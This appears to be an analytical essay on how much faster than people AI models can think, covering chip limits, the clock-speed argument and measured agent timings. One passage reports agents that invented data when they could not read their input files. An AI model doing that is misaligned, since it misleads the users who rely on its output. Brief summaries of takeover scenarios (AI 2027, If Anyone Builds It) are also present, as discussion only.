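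The dependence between layers is a much stronger objection. A chip with a multiplier for every weight could compute all the products in a matrix multiplication at once, but it would still have to add them up. Adding 8,192 products in pairs takes 13 rounds, and adding 28,672 takes 15. A layer like those of Llama 3 70B has four matrix multiplications in sequence, which require 54 rounds of addition and four of multiplication. If each round takes one clock cycle at the H100's speed, a layer takes 33 nanoseconds, and a 100-layer model could generate about 300,000 tokens per second, or 90,000 times the pace of speech. This estimate leaves out attention's own sums and the time signals take to travel.

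By this estimate, running a model at a million times the pace of speech would require either a 19-gigahertz clock or a model with no more than nine layers. Designers can fit several additions into one cycle, so these figures are not hard limits. But the engineer's ten cycles per layer leave almost no time for anything except arithmetic. The HC1 takes 1.8 microseconds per layer, which would be 1,800 cycles at 1 gigahertz. It runs a model of only 32 layers at about 5,000 times the pace of speech.

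In a machine with one multiplier per weight, the multipliers would also be idle most of the time. With a single stream, each multiplier in the 100-layer example works for one cycle out of 5,800. The engineer therefore expected that nobody would build such a machine, since the same silicon earns far more in slower systems that share their circuits. Other streams could fill the idle cycles, as in any pipeline, but they would not make the first stream faster.

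### How quickly serial speed has risen

Erdil estimated in 2025 that each GPU generation brings about 25 percent more speed at a fixed cost per token. At that rate, two more generations would add about 56 percent.

Shan, Nishball and Quilici found that software alone, in this case TileRT, can make a model up to twice as fast as ordinary software does at the same cost per output token. Doubling speed through hardware would take three generations at Erdil's rate. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's top speed is 4.1 times that of the GB300. At the GB300's top speed of 169 tokens per second, Jalapeño does about 100 times as much work per kilowatt. Both ratios compare Jalapeño with a GPU system at its least efficient. Most of the new chips will not arrive before the end of 2027.

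Limits derived from one kind of software have quickly become outdated. In January 2024, Erdil wrote that a forward pass of a typical large model takes at least about 20 milliseconds if the GPU is used efficiently, which works out to at most about 50 tokens per second. Erdil based this limit on the 100 microseconds that an efficient matrix multiplication took on an A100. Jalapeño now finishes a pass of DeepSeek R1 in a fourteenth of that 20-millisecond minimum.

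The highest speeds on large models have grown more slowly. Cerebras reached just under 1,000 tokens per second on Llama 405B in 2024 and again on Kimi K2.6 in 2026, although its newer CS-4 should be faster. Speeds on small models jumped in February 2026 with the HC1, which Bajic described as nearly ten times as fast as the best previous system on the same model.

Davies and colleagues conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens per second will take smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms, but this depends on the delays they assume for exchanges between chips. Even if reading memory took no time, each exchange could take at most 265 nanoseconds for Llama 405B to reach that speed, or 546 nanoseconds for DeepSeek-V3. The study's 200-nanosecond delay for groups of fewer than 16 chips is short enough, but groups that small cannot read the weights fast enough from any memory that would hold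 these models.

Building the weights into the circuits could avoid that conflict. Wccftech reports that Taalas has run DeepSeek R1 at 12,000 tokens per second on 30 chips, but Kaitchup calls this result a simulation. Bajic announced a large model on the company's second-generation chips for this winter.

The other way to reach 10,000 tokens per second is to produce several tokens per pass. A model that settled 20 tokens per pass, as DiffusionGemma does, would need 500 passes per second, or 2 milliseconds each. Jalapeño already runs a single-token pass of DeepSeek R1 in less than 2 milliseconds, although a pass over a whole block of tokens would take longer.

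## The argument that AI must think far faster than people

The claim that AI will think thousands or millions of times faster than people is older than today's language models and is based on the speed of the parts inside brains and computers. In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times per second, with processors, whose clocks tick about 2 billion times per second. By that measure, processors are ten million times as fast. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, adds that signals between a computer's parts could travel about two million times faster than in a brain.

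### From tens to millions

*Speed superintelligence*, a short wiki entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's main example is a whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces the workings of one person's brain. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a day.

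Bostrom describes how the world would look to an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human brain. In his example, a friend drops a teacup and the emulation watches it fall for several hours, although a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. Such a mind might prefer a virtual world or a very small body, because everything else would be too slow for it.

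The same multiple appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and the supplement uses the multiple to argue that human brains are far from the limits of physics. It says that minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, "if not millions or billions", are physically possible, and that a large lead in one or two abilities may be enough for a decisive advantage.

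*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake people, uses much smaller multiples of human speed. In March 2027, its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. By September, 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, think about 50 times as fast as people, so a week at the company is like a year to them. These speeds are enough for the plot, which only requires AI that researchers cannot keep up with, and people already take several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. A human reaction that takes 0.3 seconds would seem to last 15 seconds to an AI thinking 50 times as fast as people, and 50 minutes to one thinking 10,000 times as fast.

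These smaller figures come from memory bandwidth, not clock speeds. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes a 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth, running a model with 10 trillion 4-bit weights. If every chip has its own copy of the model and serves 440 streams, each forward pass reads 16 terabytes of weights and caches, and each stream gets 45 tokens per second. If ten chips share one copy and serve only ten streams, the speed rises to 1,350 tokens per second. The forecast uses speeds between these extremes, 230 passes per second in early 2027 and 430 at the end of the year, and puts the average at about 20 times human speed. The scenario has fewer copies than the forecast and runs them faster.

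*AI 2027* converts tokens per second into multiples of human thinking speed by assuming that people think at 10 words per second, about four times the pace of speech. Thirty times human speed is then 400 tokens per second, and fifty times is about 670.

The forecast assumes that exchanges between chips do not slow the model down. Davies and colleagues assume a delay of 1.5 microseconds per exchange for large groups of chips. At that delay, three exchanges in each of the forecast model's 250 layers would add 1.1 milliseconds to every pass. The fastest setting would drop from 1,350 tokens per second to about 540, but the speed of 230 tokens per second would drop only to about 180.

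Some people have proposed speedups between these and Bostrom's. In the discussion under Erdil's 2024 post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one participant expects AI that can found and run a company 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except where it has to wait for others. Another imagines a human-level AI running at 300 times human speed, which could write excellent simulation software and so need few physical experiments.

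| Multiple | Who uses it | What is that fast | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | A participant in the discussion of Erdil's post | A future AI that runs a company | Judgement |
| 20 to 50 | *AI 2027* | AI researchers in 2027 | Memory bandwidth of expected chips |
| 300 | Another participant | A human-level AI with improved software | Assumption |
| 10,000 | Bostrom | A brain emulation | Illustration |
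| 10,000 | *How smart could a superintelligence get?* | Human-style thinking on transistors | Clock speed, less a factor of 1,000 |
| 1 million | Bostrom | A brain emulation | Illustration |
| 10 million | Bostrom | Components, not minds | 2 gigahertz divided by 200 hertz |

### The steps of the argument

The clock argument needs two premises. One is that a computer's parts act about ten million times as often as neurons. The other is that the computer does the same computation as the brain, so that a thought takes about as many steps on either. If both are true, the computer thinks ten million times as fast. More generally,

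speed-up = (f_c / f_b) × (n_b / n_c),

where f is how many times per second a part can act, n is how many of these actions have to follow one another in a single thought, and c and b stand for computer and brain. Actions that happen at the same time do not count towards n, however many there are.

Yudkowsky used the first ratio in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson more than a decade ago. As Erdil recalls it, Yudkowsky argued that processors run at a gigahertz and brains at 1 to 100 hertz, and that computers thought more slowly only because they were still running "spreadsheet algorithms" instead of the brain's.

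The supplement to the book is more careful about the second ratio. It starts with a very simple model of the brain in which each neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuits work out which neurons fire next. Such a device would run at the speed of transistors, but the supplement concedes that it probably could not think like a person, because real spikes vary in strength and fixed circuits cannot learn. It therefore allows 1,000 transistor operations in a row for every spike, as if the spike met 999 influences on its way and each depended on the one before. With a billion operations per second and neurons that fire 100 times per second, the speed-up is still

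(1,000,000,000 / 100) × (1 / 1,000) = 10,000.

The factor of 1,000 covers only passing on a spike. A neuron also has to combine its inputs to determine whether it fires, and nobody knows how many sequential operations that requires. The supplement says a number well over a thousand would be surprising. It presents the result as a statement about what is physically possible, not an estimate of what it takes to simulate a neuron.

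### Erdil's objection

Erdil objects that each step of thought takes many clock ticks. Even the shortest matrix multiplication on an A100 takes more than 6,000 ticks, and a forward pass runs hundreds of multiplications in sequence. Erdil's 2024 estimate of 20 milliseconds per pass, or 50 tokens per second, assumes 100 layers, each with two multiplications in sequence.

An A100 that generates a token every 20 milliseconds runs through 28 million clock cycles per token. People speak about one token every 0.3 seconds, long enough for a neuron firing 200 times per second to fire 60 times. The chip's clock is seven million times as fast as the neuron, but the chip uses 470,000 times as many cycles per token as the neuron has firings, so it generates tokens about 15 times as fast as a person speaks them.

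Large models on Cerebras wafers now generate text 15 to 20 times as fast as that. Such speeds were consistent with the post's numbers, since 200 of the shortest possible multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow 1,100 tokens per second. The progress came mostly from keeping weights close to the arithmetic units and cutting delays, with little contribution from faster clocks. That supports Erdil's main point, even though the estimate is out of date.

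Erdil also argued more broadly that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. The human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about as much as an H100, but uses 20 watts to the H100's 700. A forward pass of a leading model took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP, so a machine with the brain's capacity could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil therefore prefers to compare the total computation that people and machines do.

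Bostrom's term, however, refers to how long one mind takes to finish a thought, which total computation does not measure. A person speaks only about three tokens per second, even if the brain could in principle produce 10,000. One participant replied that more throughput does not straightforwardly accelerate history, but that faster serial thought does, because decades of thinking fit into a year at 10 to 100 times human speed.

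### Faster parts and better designs

One reply to Erdil was that a neuron's spike is no more a step of thought than a clock tick is, so the comparison is equally unfair to both sides. Erdil agreed and saw this as a reason to drop the comparison. But the unfairness is far from equal, because the brain has time for only about 60 consecutive spikes per spoken token, while an A100 had time for 28 million clock ticks per token.

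Other participants argued that a machine could do what the brain does without copying it. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is for imitating the brain's internal activity, and a different process might get the same results with much less computation. Erdil accepted that software could make a model of GPT-4's quality ten times cheaper, but thought it still made sense to ask what such a model costs today.

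Faster parts also make up for a worse design. A computer whose parts are ten times as fast as the brain's can take ten times as many steps in the same time. The participant who made this point compared a bicycle with a motorcycle, which has many more parts and is faster even if they are badly made. Language models are a good example, because they use hundreds of thousands of ticks for every one the brain would need and still write faster than people speak. But an unknown design could have any speed, so this reply doesn't establish how many times faster than people an AI would think.

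Another reply is based on power density. A processor uses about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly 100,000 times the brain's 0.01. According to one participant, chip designers usually use extra power to raise clock speeds, so brain-like computation in silicon should run many orders of magnitude faster. However, extra power does not necessarily produce more computation. By Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 35 times as much power as the brain to do about the same amount of arithmetic.

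A stronger reply is that Erdil described engineering limits, not laws of physics. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes a number of sequential steps that grows only with the logarithm of N, given enough hardware to do the rest in parallel. One participant concluded that physics probably allows human-level thought at a million times human speed, as a long-term project. Such a machine would need dedicated silicon, and even then the additions alone would limit a 100-layer model at an H100's clock speed to about 90,000 times the pace of speech. This reply therefore raises the ceiling from tens to tens of thousands of times that pace, but only for hardware that nobody has built at that scale.

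### Machines that were good but slow

One participant answered Erdil that whenever AI has learned to do a task, it has done it far faster than people, from arithmetic to writing and art. Erdil replied that "far faster" covers very different amounts. A person types perhaps one word per second and a model in 2024 wrote about 20, but computers are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying 32-bit integers. Because the speedup varies so much, the pattern is little help in predicting how fast a new kind of AI will be.

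Erdil offered chess as a counterexample. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers reached a rating of only 2,400 to 2,500, the level of a strong master. Erdil argued that these programs could have matched the best players if they had vastly more time per move than their opponents, so for a while some machines could play as well as people, but more slowly.

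Another participant doubted that extra time would have helped so much, because home computers had perhaps 16 megabytes of memory and because people gained more than programs did from the extra time in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. A third participant pointed out that the comparison with correspondence chess doesn't address Erdil's argument, which gives more time only to the machine. The doubt about memory remains, since nobody in the discussion cited a match played under those conditions.

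Erdil also thinks the rule is true partly by definition, because people say a machine can do a task only once it can do it in a reasonable time. Go programs that played like good amateurs might have beaten professionals if given enough time, but nobody described them as having mastered Go slowly. Erdil accepts a weaker version of the rule, in which AI passes quickly from much slower than people to much faster because the computation it needs for a given result falls steeply. On this view, the transition depends little on the speed of any single chain of steps.

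The two sides disagree less about smaller speedups. Erdil would probably agree that for any task, some AI system will eventually be 10 to 100 times faster than a person, but expects this to come from better software and more computation rather than from the ratio of processor clock speeds to neuron firing rates.

### Speed traded for quality

Erdil argues that the time per token rises with the quality developers want, so comparing speeds means little unless quality is the same. If only the pace of output mattered, a pocket calculator or a program that picked tokens at random would think faster than GPT-4. Erdil says GPT-4 thought faster than GPT-3.5, although it took longer per token, because it got further with a difficult problem. At 50 tokens per second, a model writes about 18,000 lines of code per hour. One participant put this at more than 100 times the output of an average programmer,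 but conceded that the models of 2024 could write little except routine code.

A participant suggested comparing speeds only on tasks that both sides can do. By that measure, the calculator is faster than GPT-4 at sums, and GPT-4 is about 100 times as fast as people at the tasks they share, but there is no speed to compare on research that GPT-4 cannot do. This is close to Bostrom's definition, which counts a mind's speed only if the mind can do everything a human mind can.

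Developers have used much of the improvement in hardware for purposes other than speed. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra in standard mode wrote about 50 tokens per second, the same figure Erdil had calculated for the models and chips of nearly three years earlier. Part of the reason is that developers use larger batches, which make tokens cheaper, and that some models are larger.

But this trade-off does not keep AI close to human speed. Customers who pay more can get the same GPT-6 Astra at several times the speed, so its speed is limited by price as well as by quality. The trade-off also shifts as designs improve. Inception, for example, has made its diffusion models far larger without making them slower.

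### Where the clock argument holds

The argument does not prove that AI must think millions of times faster than people, because it assumes the number of steps per thought, which is the point in dispute. The ratio of ten million is an upper limit on the speed advantage only for a machine that repeats the brain's steps one by one. A machine can exceed it by using a method with fewer steps, which is how computers multiply ten billion times faster than people.

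An emulation would be such a machine, so the premise that it does the same computation is true by design, but it would still have to move data. One participant's figures were 86 billion neurons and 1,000 connections per neuron. If each connection takes up one byte and the program updates all of them 100 times per simulated second, it would have to read 86 terabytes 100 times per second to keep pace with a person. That takes the memory bandwidth of about 1,100 B200s, and running at 10,000 times human speed would take about 11 million.

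About 2,000 of Cerebras's WSE-3 wafers could hold the 86 terabytes in on-chip memory and read them fast enough for nearly 5,000 times human speed. But each wafer would hold 44 million neurons, and sending one bit for each of them through its 150-gigabyte-per-second connection would take 37 microseconds. With one such exchange per update, the emulation could run at most 270 times as fast as a person. Sending messages only for neurons that fire would raise that limit, while a more realistic model of the neuron could lower it considerably. The supplement's claim that existing hardware would allow 10,000 times human speed is therefore plausible for transistors but not for existing computers.

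An emulation's owner would also have to want that much speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that if computation is the main cost, running an emulation at half the speed costs about half as much. Slowing it down saves money until storing its memory becomes the larger expense. Hanson estimates this would happen between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, so some emulations might think far more slowly than people.

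Language models are not emulations, and the speed multiples in the tens do not depend on the clock argument. In August 2026, OpenAI announced 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 56 times human speed by the measure in *AI 2027* and slightly more than the scenario gives Agent-4 for September 2027. This compares only passes per second, and the scenario's agents get more out of each pass. They send thousands of numbers from one pass to the next instead of a single token, and those numbers could carry more than 1,000 times as much information.

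## Comparing tokens per second with human thought

GPT-6 Astra writes about 50 tokens per second in standard mode and up to 300 in Ultrafast mode, and GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 750 on Cerebras wafers. To express these speeds as multiples of human speed, we need an estimate of how many tokens per second a person produces. Plausible estimates range from less than one to about 90, so the multiple depends more on the estimate chosen than on the service.

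### Speaking, typing and writing

A token is about three quarters of a word, so someone who speaks 150 words a minute produces 150 / 0.75 = 200 tokens a minute, or 3.3 per second. Fifty tokens per second is 50 / 3.3 = 15 times the pace of speech, 300 is 90 times, and 750 is 225 times.

Typing gives nearly the same result. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how fast people process information, gives an advanced typist's speed as 120 words a minute, or 2.7 tokens per second. The three model speeds are 19, 113 and 281 times that.

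A convenient conversion for long outputs is 10,000 tokens to an hour of human thought, or 2.8 tokens per second, which is between typical typing and speaking speeds. By this measure, a 60,000-token chain of reasoning is six hours of thought, and a model running at 750 tokens per second writes it in 80 seconds.

Finished prose takes people much longer, because they plan, check and revise. A writer who completes, say, 500 words an hour produces 0.19 tokens per second, and a model generating 750 tokens per second would be about 4,000 times as fast. This overstates the model's advantage, because the model also writes a lot that never reaches the reader. If it generates ten tokens for each one in the final text, it is about 400 times as fast as the writer. With the same overhead, a model generating 50 tokens per second would be 27 times as fast.

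### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measure human speed in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit. A typist who writes two words per second, at five letters per word, therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

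People take in information at similar rates in very different activities. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record holder who studied one for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 5 bits per second. Blindfolded cubers spend about as much time studying the cube as turning it, so Zheng and Meister doubt that slow hands limit the rate. They also argue that people consciously follow one line of thought at a time, as even chess grandmasters do when they consider possible moves one after another.

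If each letter carries one bit, a token carries 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 bits, so 10 bits per second is 2.7 tokens per second, the same as the typist's speed. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by a researcher at the robot maker 1X, instead equates 10 bits with one token from a vocabulary of 1,024, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. By that measure, a person produces one token per second, and the three models are 50, 300 and 750 times as fast. This conversion would be right only if all 1,024 tokens were equally likely at every step, which is never the case in real text.

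The count of bits is uncertain. Zheng and Meister list 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages but 13 for listening to English, although people listen as fast as others speak. Most of that threefold difference must come from how researchers estimate the information in a word.

A bigger difficulty is that the rate leaves out the work behind an action. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate counts only information that changes the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. By this rule, a person who thinks for twenty minutes before answering yes or no has produced one bit, as has a model that writes 60,000 tokens of reasoning before the same answer. Comparing a model's 50 tokens per second with a person's 10 bits per second therefore counts the model's intermediate steps but not the person's.

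In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates.

### How fast people talk to themselves

Inner speech seems closer to thought than typing does, but its speed depends on its form. *Inner Speech*, a research review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), distinguishes an expanded form, which resembles ordinary conversation, from a condensed one, in which most of the words drop out. In the condensed form, a single word such as "interview" may bring to mind an appointment, the worry about it and the need to prepare.

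Expanded inner speech runs at about the pace of speaking. *The Rate of Inner Speech* (Brock, 2008) found no significant difference in speed when participants silently said the first thing that came to mind and then repeated it aloud. *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016) found that 20 adults were slightly faster when they spoke silently. Participants in both studies timed themselves.

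Kuwamizu, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, avoided this problem by fixing the counting time at 45 seconds. Participants reached 46.9 on average silently and 45.2 aloud. When they added a noun to each number ("one cat, two cats"), they reached 33.6 silently and 29.7 aloud, a difference of 13 percent. When they counted in steps of two, three or four, the silent and spoken speeds were again almost equal. Nobody asked them to count as fast as they could, so these are comfortable speeds rather than limits.

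The estimate for condensed inner speech is far higher, at more than 4,000 words a minute, or 89 tokens per second. It comes from Korba's 1990 experiment, whose abstract Curionic reprints in *Inner speech can clock in at 4,000 words per minute*. Participants solved verbal problems silently while electrodes recorded their speech muscle activity. They then reported the few words that had gone through their minds and expanded them into a full account of their solution. The estimate is the length of the full account divided by the time they took to solve the problem. By this measure, a model at 50 tokens per second is slower than a person, and one at 750 is only about eight times as fast.

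However, the participants didn't say most of those words, even silently, but supplied them afterwards. Korba compared the muscle activity with the short version, not the long one. At five bits per word, 4,000 words a minute is 333 bits per second, over 30 times the rate that Zheng and Meister found. The two results are compatible if a condensed word picks out an idea the person already has, and the full statement then follows with few further choices. In that case, the 4,000 words measure how long the thoughts are when stated in full, and the number of separate steps is much smaller.

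The estimate also applies poorly to hard problems. In Fernyhough's model, people normally use condensed inner speech and switch to the expanded form under stress or on demanding tasks. If that is right, someone working through a difficult proof thinks in words at close to the pace of speech, and models write their longest reasoning on such proofs.

This table puts the yardsticks side by side. The last three columns give the model's speed divided by the person's:

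| Measure of human pace | Human tokens per second | Model at 50 | Model at 300 | Model at 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished prose, 500 words an hour (illustration) | 0.19 | 270 | 1,620 | 4,050 |
| 10 bits per second, 10 bits per token | 1 | 50 | 300 | 750 |
| Typing, 120 words a minute (also 10 bits per second at one bit per letter) | 2.7 | 19 | 113 | 281 |
| 10,000 tokens per hour of thought | 2.8 | 18 | 108 | 270 |
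| Speech, 150 words a minute | 3.3 | 15 | 90 | 225 |
| Reading, 28 to 45 bits per second | 7.5–12 | 4–7 | 25–40 | 63–100 |
| 10 words per second, assumed in *AI 2027* | 13.3 | 4 | 23 | 56 |
| Condensed inner speech, 4,000 words a minute | 89 | 0.6 | 3 | 8 |

The reading figures are Zheng and Meister's, converted at 3.75 bits per token. *AI 2027* assumes a rate for human thought close to the upper end of that range, which in effect means that people think about as fast as they can read.

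### Why a token is not a unit of thought

Every row of the table treats a model's token as equal to a person's. But a token can be a comma, half of a long word or the name of a theorem, and the same token may settle a difficult question in one place and complete a set phrase in another.

People also think without words. In 2024, Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but switched between tasks just as well. The researchers concluded that some people have no inner speech. A commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, calls that conclusion unfounded, since the study compared people who reported low and high levels. Even so, if people can do some tasks equally well with much less inner speech, a count of words cannot measure how fast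 they think.

Models do a lot of work inside each forward pass that never appears in the text. This is how GPT-5.5 could answer many of Ward and colleagues' questions that take a person three minutes, without written reasoning. At 50 tokens per second, a ten-token answer takes 0.2 seconds, plus half a second before the first token appears. When the model is right, it is therefore about 250 times as fast as the person, whereas its token rate in the table is only 15 times the pace of speech.

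On other problems the error goes the opposite way, because the model writes far more than a person would need. Both effects fit into one formula:

speed-up on a task = (r_m / r_h) × (n_h / n_m),

where r is the number of tokens per second, n the number of tokens the task takes, and m and h stand for model and human. A model that writes at 15 times the pace of speech but needs five times as many tokens finishes three times as fast.

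It is hard to say how much of a model's reasoning is superfluous, and the evidence is indirect. Three Chinese models used two to three times as much text as Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same hard mathematical problems, though the models also differ in ability.

*BIABench* (2026) tests how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) analyze biological images. It sorted up to 18 GPT-5.6 Sol runs of each task into thirds by duration. The average scores of the shortest and longest thirds differed by only 0.03, and sorting by the number of output tokens gave the same pattern. Runs that scored below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, while those that scored at least 0.5 took 10.

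So an agent that took longer over a given task did not, on average, do it better. But stopping early might not have worked, because some long runs may have needed the extra steps to recover from an obstacle. Part of the difference between 21 and 10 minutes also probably comes from harder tasks, which take longer and fail more often. Shortening the reasoning in otherwise identical runs would better test whether the extra reasoning was redundant.

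### Timing people and models on the same task

In the formula, n_h / r_h is the time the person takes, and n_m / r_m is the time the model takes. Dividing the person's time by the model's gives the speed-up without any assumption about tokens. This is useful because nobody can observe how many tokens a person's thought contains or how fast they pass.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) timed people and AI agents on 16 tasks from data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and let them use any software, including AI. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open program OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers recorded every action and screen, and a program checked how far each worker had got through the task.

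On the tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3 percent less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. They also took 96.4 percent fewer actions, about one for every 28 of a person's, so each of their actions took roughly three times as long as a human one. The actions are not quite comparable, because an agent may enter an entire file in one step while a person types it phrase by phrase. Still, the agents finished sooner because they did more with each action, even though they acted at a slower rate.

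The agents' work was also worse. When some agents could not read the files they were given, they invented data or looked for substitutes on the web. The freelancers often did more than the task required. Two out of three designed a web page that also worked on phones and tablets, while all the agents' pages were for laptops only. A person who made an equally rough version would have finished sooner, so 8.5 probably overstates the speed-up at equal quality. Newer models succeed at much more, but in standard mode they hardly write faster, so writing speed alone gives no reason to expect a much higher multiple.

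More recent evidence points to a lead of similar size. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the research organisation METR last updated in May 2026, reports that agents are "typically several times faster" than people on tasks the agents complete. The tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and computer security. METR attributes the lead largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and need to look up less, and partly to faster coding. METR does not publish exact times because they vary too much with the provider and the agent's set-up.

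METR's human times come from skilled professionals with about five years of experience who were new to the project. It thinks someone who already knew the project would be faster. An agent's advantage over an experienced employee is therefore smaller than its advantage over a newcomer.

All these comparisons leave out the tasks the agent fails, which tend to be harder. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents in METR's tests often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder.

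In quick exchanges, the delay before the first token matters more than how many tokens per second the model writes afterwards. *Ultra Instinct* puts this delay at about half a second for the large chat models of 2025, and at up to a second for voice assistants. These systems could therefore react only once or twice per second, while people in conversation respond to each other five to ten times per second.

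### The length of a task and the time it takes

METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon would be the same whether the agent took ten minutes or ten hours on such a task, though people easily mistake it for a measure of speed.

Token speed and the horizon can change independently. If a provider moves a model to chips that generate tokens 15 times as fast, every run gets shorter, but the model can do only the same tasks as before, unless a time limit had been cutting it off. Better training can double the horizon without speeding up token generation. A rise in the horizon from two hours to sixteen therefore does not mean that AI thinks eight times as fast.

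A long horizon still matters for speed because it determines which tasks the speed applies to. METR counts a task as long only if it cannot easily be divided. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematical problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and a provider could finish sooner by running more streams. Debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next fault, counts as a long task, and the time it takes depends on serial speed. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set, so it can no longer say how long these tasks can be for the strongest models.

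### Which multiples hold up

In standard mode, models write 15 to 20 times as fast as people speak or type, and on the fastest hardware that serves a leading model, they write over 200 times as fast. This comparison of output is safe because speaking and typing speeds have been measured and are within about 25 percent of each other. The same multiples apply to thought if "thinking" means producing explicit reasoning in words, because expanded inner speech is hardly faster than speech.

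For finished work, AI's measured speed advantage over people is much smaller, at about 8.5 times in the one study with exact figures and "several times" in METR's tests. Both were measured at ordinary serving speeds. If an agent 8.5 times as fast as a person spent all its time writing at 50 tokens per second, raising its speed to 750 tokens per second would make it about 128 times as fast as the person (8.5 × 15). That is an upper limit, because agents also wait for the tools they use.

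In measured comparisons, models write hundreds of times faster than people. A similar ratio is plausible for short questions that a model answers without written reasoning, but unproved for long tasks. The ratio reaches the thousands only when a model's raw output is compared with a person's finished prose, and none of these comparisons comes near a million.

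## What faster tokens do for the time a whole task takes

When a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a bug, the agent searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the code and runs tests. According to *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026), this takes dozens of requests to the model. In each request, the model reads the latest results, reasons about them and writes a command. A program on the user's computer then runs the command, and the model usually cannot continue until it has the output.

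*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates an agent's time as the delay before the first token, plus the time to write the output, plus the time its tools take. An agent that makes many requests has the first delay every time, and it may also have to wait for a person. In full,

time per task = R × d + n / r + T + P,

where R is the number of requests, d the average delay before the first token (which includes reading the prompt), n the number of tokens the agent writes, r its serial speed, T the time its tools take and P the time it waits for people. Faster decoding shortens only n / r.

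### Where an agent's time goes

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's agent program Claude Code with two open models of 27 and 31 billion weights on a pair of H100s. Across five sets of tasks, the model took 71 to 98 percent of the time and the tools took the rest. Decoding made up at least 91 percent of the model's time, even though the agents' contexts often grew to tens of thousands of tokens. The server kept the KV cache from earlier requests, which covered 85 to 99.5 percent of each new prompt, so little of each prompt was left to process.

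This works only while the caches fit into memory. When the researchers raised the number of agents on one server from 15 to 25, the share of prompt tokens already in the cache fell from 99 to 19 percent, and each agent's writing speed fell from 30 to 10 tokens per second.

Other kinds of agents spend more time waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed ten applications and found that in five of them, tools and other programs took at least as long as the model. An agent that operates a desktop computer spent over 70 percent of its time waiting for the desktop. An agent that does machine learning research spent 90 percent of its time waiting for its experiments to run.

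Coding agents fall in between, and the results depend on what the researchers count. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that running commands took 39 percent of the time on three sets of coding tasks. *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counts the time to start the agent and its isolated environment, which was 31 to 48 percent of the total. The model's reasoning took 40 to 45 percent. Most of the tool time went to shell commands, and running tests was the largest part of that.

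Some tool calls take much longer than the average. In *SPORK* (2026), half of the tool calls on a set of web research tasks finished within 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

These shares apply only at the token speed used in each test. If an agent spends 90 seconds writing and 10 seconds waiting for tools, the tools take 10 percent of its time. If it writes ten times as fast, the writing takes 9 seconds and the tools take 53 percent of the total.

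### Amdahl's law

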